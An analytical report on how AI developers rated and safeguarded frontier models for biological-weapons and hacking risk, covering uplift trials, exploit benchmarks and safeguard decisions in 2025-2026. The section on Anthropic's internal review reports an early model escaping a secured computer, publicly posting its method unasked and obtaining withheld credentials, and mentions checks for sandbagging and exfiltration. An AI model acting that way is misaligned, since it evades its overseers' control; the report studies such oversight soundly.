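ExploitBench is the only result in the table that concerns a dangerous ability. OpenAI was considering changing Sol's score back to 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning setting that customers could not buy. The lower score is fairer for comparing products, but the higher one is more relevant to a capability assessment, because OpenAI's staff, or someone who stole the model, might be able to use the stronger setting. The change also affects how large the improvement from Sol to Astra looks. It did not determine Astra's safeguards, because OpenAI had already said in August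 that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

### Did any revision change a threshold decision?

No entry in these Anthropic logs changed a decision about a threshold, and GPT-4.5 kept its ratings. The closest thing to an exception is in the Fable 5 card. On 25 June, two weeks after launch, Anthropic edited the summary to describe the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low" instead of "low". The rating was already "very low" in the detailed findings of the 11 June text from Anthropic (2026), so the edit corrected a summary that had overstated the risk.

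A change to Anthropic's policy may have mattered more than any correction to a card. In spring 2026 the company reworded its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Under the old text, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The new text requires more help from the model, which must substitute for a kind of expertise that perhaps a few hundred people worldwide have, but it also covers less destructive weapons, since damage on the scale of COVID-19 is now enough. In the Opus 4.8 card, published on 28 May, Anthropic called the change a clarification and said it expected its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold to hold under either wording.

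Twelve days later, Anthropic had to apply the new wording to Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. It placed Mythos 5 below the threshold, but found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances. That sounds much like "significantly help" in the old text, but the old text covered only weapons far worse than COVID-19, so it is unclear what it would have required. Anthropic added filters for advanced biology to Fable 5 anyway, so the rewording may have made little difference to what the public could do with the model.

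## When did developers raise safeguards before they were sure they had to?

In May 2025, developers began raising safeguards as a precaution when they were unsure whether their models required them. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it added biology filters to Fable 5 even though it had placed the underlying model below its threshold for novel weapons.

| Model | Danger | First public warning | Raise | What the developer could say |
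|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | February 2025 | ASL-3, May 2025 | Need for ASL-3 not yet determined |
| ChatGPT agent | Biological and chemical weapons | February 2025, repeated in June | High, July 2025 | No definitive evidence |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN weapons | August 2025, at release | Extra protections, August 2025 | Early-warning level reached |
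| GPT-5.3-Codex | Hacking | 10 December 2025 | High, 5 February 2026 | No definitive evidence |
| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | 7 August 2026 | Controls for a possible Critical model, August 2026 | Could not rule Critical out, then confirmed it on 1 September |

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its basic protections, ASL-2. It judged the model well below its threshold for significantly helping people with basic scientific training develop weapons. But the model had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold soon. It then decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protections even if it hadn't established that they were needed, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It wanted the protections ready early and expected to find faults in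 the first version.

The early decision gave Anthropic time to test its new filters before Opus 4 went on sale. The company added them to 3.7 Sonnet and offered outsiders rewards for getting past them. The filters initially covered only biological weapons. To protect Opus 4 from theft, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

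Opus 4 did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests. Some outside experts who had tried to get dangerous help from it said it was different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic also ran a trial in which two groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the help from Claude as notable and as one factor in the ASL-3 decision.

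Anthropic still had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that ASL-3 was unnecessary. Anthropic explained that its policy required the higher level for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold, so the raise was less voluntary than the word "precautionary" suggests. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested alongside Opus 4, improved less and did not come near the ASL-3 threshold.

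Later testing never settled the question. Anthropic was still describing its biology evidence as ambiguous in February 2026, nine months after the raise.

### ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

OpenAI warned in its deep research card of February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June it repeated the warning and set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice in this way. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* overstates this when it reports that the agent "did indeed rate" High.

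OpenAI's raised safeguards included a two-stage filter. A fast program picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model selected which answers to block. OpenAI has kept its later frontier models at High in biology, and their test scores have risen. On a set of unpublished laboratory problems, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% in September 2026. This makes the High rating more plausible for later models, but it does not show that the rating was right for the July 2025 agent.

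Google's framework sets an early-warning level below the critical capability level so that the company has time to respond. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that spends longer on hard problems, had reached the early-warning level for CBRN weapons. It added protections while it continued its assessment. Using a deliberately low warning level is a more orderly way to handle doubt than deciding case by case, though the public learned that Deep Think had reached it only when Google released the model.

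### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first precautionary increase in safeguards against hacking came eight weeks after a warning from OpenAI. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on 10 December, reported that the company's models had raised their score on hacking challenges from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High. It had rated the November model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below High, and in December it rated its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High too.

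OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman wrote that it was the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. However, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached High, but could not rule it out because the model had passed all of OpenAI's three warning tests.

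Each test was meant to measure a skill that OpenAI had found in past attacks that did severe harm. Competition puzzles tested the ability to find and exploit flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better on them than GPT-5.2-Codex. On CVE-Bench, which tested consistency using real flaws in web applications, the score rose from 87% to 90%. The largest gain came on OpenAI's "cyber range", a set of simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts, and the networks had no defenders to notice and intervene.

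OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If OpenAI based that judgement on CVE-Bench, the two ratings were separated by only three percentage points. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so that is about three runs out of 102.

Outside results were also mixed. The security company Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, against 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. But the general-purpose GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not rated High, succeeded in 100% and did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in Irregular's other two categories. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. On OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5.3-Codex did better, with 80% against 47% for GPT-5.2. Differences in scaffolds may explain part of the conflict. OpenAI could not tell whether GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the High threshold, and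 Irregular's figures leave some doubt about whether it was the first model to come close.

### Did OpenAI raise only half of its safeguards?

Five days after the release, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop a High model from acting against its developer's wishes, for example by sabotaging research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had installed protections against misuse by customers but apparently not these safeguards, and argued that this broke California's SB 53, in force since January.

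OpenAI answered that such safeguards were necessary only when High hacking ability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

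The timing counts against OpenAI, because explaining the rule only when its first High model arrived invites the suspicion that the model shaped the explanation. The card itself has a more serious problem. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy, yet it wrote that the cyber-range results suggested improved "long-horizon autonomy" and counted them as evidence for treating the model as High. The US government's testing centre saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.

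OpenAI acted as though the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but acted as though the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not measure that well either. Its substitute tests may have justified the second decision. OpenAI also monitored its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate if the framework did require internal safeguards. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

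### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI announced on Friday 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

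The slowdown was also partly due to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. It had spent the previous weeks preparing for that result, so it could release the model two days later, on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), which announced the finding, said the company's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of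 attempts to talk it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI had promised to halt development at Critical, but in August it paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. This was arguably consistent with the promise, since the company only suspected at that stage that the threshold had been reached and was specifying controls as it went. But a promise to halt gives little protection against dangers inside the company if it takes effect only after weeks of confirmation.

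The automated tests alone were not enough to support the finding. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the code that repaired it, and must build a working attack. It gets five attempts and receives full credit if one succeeds completely. Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the flaws were old enough that Astra could have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

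OpenAI then built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the target much more often than Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. Astra could not have remembered those from its training data, so contamination does not explain the whole result.

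Even the newer test did not match the definition of Critical, however, since the model started from flaws that others had found. The closest evidence came from trials in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and then supervised it only for safety, without offering ideas or direction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two targets:

- In a widely used browser, Astra found several unknown flaws and broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours.
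- In a hardened operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws and turn an ordinary account into one with full control.

In these trials, Astra could use the web and direct up to 64 copies of itself. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

Irregular's results support the Critical rating less clearly. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and succeeded at least once in 9 of 10 long attack scenarios. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's own browser attack worked with the sandbox switched off.

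Both sets of findings can be right, because they concern different targets and perhaps different amounts of effort. The definition of Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI described complete successes against one browser and one operating system. Whether two targets count as "many" is a matter of judgement. OpenAI was probably right to apply the higher rating, since success without human guidance against two very different targets makes success against others likely. Still, Astra is the only one of the five models for which the developer moved from doubt to a positive finding.

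### What can outsiders learn from a raise?

One reading of these raises is that the safety plans worked. A developer that waits for proof will sometimes install its safeguards after the danger has arrived, while one that acts on doubt mostly risks annoying customers and delaying a product. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a model has crossed the line, *C* is the cost of an unnecessary raise and *L* is the loss from a missed danger. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, raising them is the better choice when

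p > C / (C + L)

If a miss would cost 99 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should raise its safeguards whenever the chance exceeds 1%.

An outsider who sees a developer raise its safeguards learns only that the developer's estimate of the chance that the model had the relevant ability was above some cut-off, which could be 1% or 60%. The threshold in the published plan described an ability, but the tests could not establish whether the model had it, so the decision depended on the company's tolerance for risk. A company under more commercial pressure could look at the same scores and decline to raise its safeguards, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. The CVE-Bench scores of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex differed so little that such a decision could easily go either way.

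Both readings are correct. Raising safeguards before knowing whether a model needs them protects well against that model's risks, but it is poor evidence of how dangerous models have become.

### Did the biology raises turn out to be necessary?

The best evidence comes from trials that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which took place in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, while OpenAI and Google were making their biology decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to the two groups. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use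 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

AI made no detectable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of 22 recorded steps. The models were weakest at a task that required choosing DNA sequences and materials, and they often chose wrongly. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

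This result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate, we would expect about ten successes instead of five, and chance can often hide a difference like that in groups of this size. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to a more than twofold improvement.

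Results were very different for computer-based work. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to more than 17% with AI. The often-quoted figure of 4.16 is for the odds of a correct answer, so "four times as accurate" slightly overstates the gain. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, and the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Most participants (89.6%) said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The comparison was less strict than the laboratory trial because some participants switched between the two conditions and everyone knew which one they were in.

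*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from these two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Planning an attack falls between the two, and trials of planning have had mixed results. The early trials came from the research organization RAND and from OpenAI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's test of a model before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a small trial by the AI company Reflection, which compared its model with an existing one instead of with the internet.

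| Planning trial | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Internet with or without a model from summer 2023 | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biology PhDs and 50 students | Internet with or without GPT-4 | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Internet with or without Claude | Notable help |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 33 PhD-level biologists | Internet with or without AI models | Average score 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, but no fully workable plan |
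| Gupta and colleagues | People with little or no training in the field | Public tools with or without the model | Confirmed help with radiological plans only |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices | Beam or Kimi K3 | Not statistically significant |

Experts who grade a written plan cannot tell whether its author could carry it out, and participants in several of these trials used models that are now obsolete. Two of the clearest gains, in the 2026 Anthropic trial and the study by Zhang and colleagues, involved trained biologists and computer-based tasks, but the thresholds behind the 2025 safeguard increases were mainly about novices making real weapons.

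On this evidence, developers who raised their biology safeguards in 2025 probably did so before their models could help many novices complete the laboratory work. Precautions should come early, and the remaining uncertainty was large enough to justify these. The null result is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. People have become more practised at using AI since then, and the review cites work in which newer models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus.

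Waiting for the trial would have been impractical in any case, since Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, nine months after Opus 4's release. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months, outside the release schedule, and urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are urgently needed.

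## Was the 2026 jump in hacking ability seen coming?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. Only selected organisations that maintain important software could use it, and only for defensive work. Within two weeks, people were arguing over whether the model had started a new period of AI hacking or Anthropic was exaggerating a fairly normal improvement, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026).

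Much of the argument depends on the difference between finding a flaw in a program and building an exploit, which means turning the flaw into a working attack. An attacker needs both skills, and Mythos Preview improved more at one than the other.

### From two working exploits to 181

Anthropic's clearest comparison tested its models on flaws in the web browser Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had found the flaws in version 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed them in version 148. Anthropic gave each model 50 groups of crashes caused by these flaws and asked it to build an exploit that would run an attacker's own code. Each model had five attempts per group, or 250 in all, and received half credit for partial control.

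In the figures usually quoted, Mythos Preview gained at least partial control in 84% of attempts, against 15.2% for Opus 4.6. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the charts in Anthropic's system card, puts full success at 72.4% for Mythos Preview and 0.8% for Opus 4.6. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same Mythos Preview result as 181 working exploits and 29 partial ones. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

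The test was easier than attacking a real browser because Anthropic left out Firefox's protective sandbox and other defences. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Without them, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell to 4.4%, although it still gained partial control about as often. Opus 4.6 had almost no full successes with or without them, so the gap between the models is real, but the 72.4% depends heavily on two unusually useful flaws.

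| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (competition puzzles) | 100% | 100% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws in real software) | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox, full success | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Firefox without the two easiest flaws, at least partial control | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| Firefox without the two easiest flaws, full success | About 0% | 4.4% |
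| Fully patched open-source programs taken over in an in-house test | 0 | 10 |

The Cybench scores come from *Section 3*, part of the same online summary.

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on current software. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model found it and several dozen other problems in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

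Outside testers who had an early snapshot also found limits. The model was the first to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the network had no active defenders. The snapshot failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. AISI called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

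### Six weeks of use inside Anthropic

Early signs in training suggested that the model had very strong general abilities, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems. For the first time, Anthropic held a model back for a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement and well before Anthropic's partners had the model.

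During the review, teams ran about a dozen quick checks, according to Anthropic's system card. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal Anthropic's model files or security keys. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

These checks mainly tested what the model was inclined to do, and the card lists no test of finding or exploiting software flaws among them. In their post of 7 April, Carlini and colleagues describe what they had found "over the past month", which suggests that most of the hacking results came after staff had the model. If so, Anthropic measured the ability in time to protect the public but too late to guide its own first use of the model.

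That early use did expose a danger. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a secured computer. It succeeded and gained broad internet access. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. It did not reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own files. In other cases, early versions got hold of credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them.

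Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them internally. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because that behaviour was rare and appeared in long working sessions that are hard to reproduce in a test. The one-day limit also encouraged testers to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile and planned to repeat it with better preparation.

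Outsiders' information was out of date throughout this period. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but it no longer applied to a model the company was already using.

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Outsiders cannot check this, but it is plausible, because much of the understanding needed to repair a program also helps in breaking it. If true, it makes forecasting harder, because a developer that monitors only its security training could miss a jump in hacking ability that comes from better general coding ability.

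### A restriction that no threshold required

Anthropic limited access to give defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier tools for finding flaws did, but think attackers could gain the advantage during the transition. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) name the model's ability to build exploits as a primary reason for the restriction. They were most worried that it could combine several steps into a complete attack.

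Partners received the model through Project Glasswing, under terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because defenders often need to do the same things as attackers. Mozilla soon reported that early access had helped it find 271 security flaws in time for the release of Firefox 150.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) concerns hacking. That version took effect on 24 February, the day internal use of Mythos Preview began. Anthropic revised the policy on 2 April, five days before the announcement, and described one change as a clarification that it remained free to take measures the policy did not require,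 such as pausing development.

The previous edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), set no threshold for hacking but listed "Cyber Operations" as an ability that needed continuing study, with the discovery of new chains of exploitable flaws as an example. For models with advanced hacking skills, it proposed considering tiered access or a phased release. Anthropic did something close to this with Mythos Preview, but had removed the passage by then. GovAI noted that the company did not explain the removal, and suggested that it may have come to see such risks as unlikely to be catastrophic.

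Anthropic still covered hacking in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with a California law requiring large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. The document covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers by ability. Its definition of large-scale harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The Responsible Scaling Policy mainly covers much worse outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. An attack on a hospital network or a bank could easily meet the California document's definition while falling far short of the outcomes in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

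The omission is still odd, because in the month Anthropic rewrote its policy, the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reported that every member of the Forum, an industry body, had published a framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic is a member, but that description fits Anthropic's compliance framework better than its main policy.

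The Mythos decision could be taken as evidence that thresholds matter less than the judgement of the people in charge. Anthropic saw a danger its policy did not cover and voluntarily gave up revenue from general sales of its best model. If it had followed a rigid plan, it might have completed four checks and released the model.

But a voluntary restriction does not oblige the company to restrict its next model. Because Anthropic had published no threshold for hacking, it never had to say in advance how much ability would be too much, or what would have to change before it could sell such a model. Outsiders therefore had no standard for judging whether the restriction began too late or ended too early. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, still had no threshold for hacking, even though hacking ability had by then shaped the company's most important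 release decision of the year.

### How far above the trend was it?

The research organisation Epoch AI tried to measure the jump by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025 and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of it. Someone planning from that line would have expected such a model around November 2026. The estimate is rough, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

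Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. It also found that scores on several of the benchmarks were near the maximum, which hid the difference between the two models. In AISI's "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack, the April version succeeded in three of ten attempts and no other model succeeded.

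Nobody could have calculated Epoch AI's figure in April, though, because the gap became clear partly through two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, that appeared later. The straight line is also an assumption. If progress was already speeding up, a straight line would make the next strong model look like a surprise. AISI's finding that hacking ability rises faster when testers allow larger computing budgets supports that possibility, since testing earlier models with small computing budgets would have made the trend look too flat.

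The evidence for a jump is weaker when it comes to finding flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed across 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, so part of the increase may be due to more searching. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models on the same budget.

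Some evidence suggests that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had reportedly already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools.

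AISLE's claim is that small models can recognise the flaws, which may be much easier than finding them among thousands of files. If small models could also find the same flaws unaided, the world had underestimated AI hacking for months. Anthropic had noticed that its own earlier model could find flaws. It reported that Opus 4.6 had found serious ones almost everywhere the company looked, including in the core of the Linux operating system.

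A missed ability to build exploits would be more serious. Anthropic later tested how well its models could turn newly published security patches into attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 Firefox patches. Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits when it switched off their safeguards. Earlier tests may therefore have missed some of this ability, but they are unlikely to have missed one as strong as Mythos Preview's, because Opus 4.6 scored very low in the Firefox test.

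A second developer soon produced a similar jump. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) places both Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol far above the earlier trend. It argues that by July, benchmarks and expert assessments had given good reason to expect serious attacks from such models. That is a fair point about July, but most of the evidence the article cites concerns Mythos or Sol, so it does not show that anyone had foreseen the April jump.

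Anthropic's 2025 policy shows that people had foreseen this kind of danger, and OpenAI had been publicly preparing for High hacking ability since December 2025. But the timing and size of the jump surprised even the company that built the model.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models this strong widely, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it widely released Claude Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5.

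Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. In simulated attacks by Irregular, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of attempts, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. The more important change was that anyone could now use a model with this underlying ability, provided the filters worked.

Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. Anthropic objected. It began restoring the models on 1 July. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that when Fable 5 returned worldwide, Anthropic published more detail about its hacking safeguards. These sort requests into four groups, from prohibited to harmless, and allow, monitor or block them accordingly. Anthropic also proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions.

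These measures suggest that the government was worried about people using jailbreaks to reach the model's hacking ability, and its choice of export controls suggests concern about foreign users. Neither establishes why the department acted. The order also does not show that Anthropic had underestimated the model, since the company had been publicly describing this level of hacking ability since April. But Anthropic's main policy had no hacking threshold, so the company and the government had no agreed standard for judging that ability.

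### Did any threshold cover the weaknesses in cryptography?

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages, payments and software updates. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, they did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

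OpenAI's thresholds come closest to covering such a discovery, because a weakness in a common encryption method could eventually expose many systems at once. But its definitions of High and Critical hacking ability both require working attacks, so finding a mathematical weakness that nobody can yet use against a real system would probably not meet either definition.

Anthropic's policy fits a discovery about encryption less well. Its closest threshold concerns automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Cryptography matches that description, although Anthropic's examples are energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, the company tests only for AI research, checking whether models could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of progress. A model could make an important discovery about encryption without doing either. The compliance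 framework covers cyber offence more generally, so an actual attack on encryption would fall within its scope.

Both companies' plans also rely mainly on controlling a model, by filtering what users can ask and preventing its theft. But someone who obtained a description of a weakness in cryptography might be able to develop an attack without using the model that helped to find it, so a filter on the model would not stop them.

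## Did the Hugging Face intrusion show that GPT-5.6 was rated too low?

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had published thresholds for hacking by 2026, so outsiders could compare its rating of a model with what its models later did. OpenAI published the full version of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on 9 July, after a preview in June. It rated all three models in the family (Sol and the smaller Terra and Luna) High for hacking, but below Critical. It wrote that in testing, Sol and Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Two days after the full card appeared, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

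### How OpenAI ruled out Critical

Sol solved 96.7% of OpenAI's competition puzzles, so they gave little idea of its upper limit. OpenAI relied mainly on VulnLMP to rule out a Critical rating. In this internal test, a model looks for unknown flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. Sol worked on this for days at a time with a large amount of computing power. It found credible flaws and turned some of them into partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI said Sol's main weakness was judging which leads deserved more work. OpenAI also ruled out a Critical rating for Terra and Luna because they did worse than Sol on other hacking tests.

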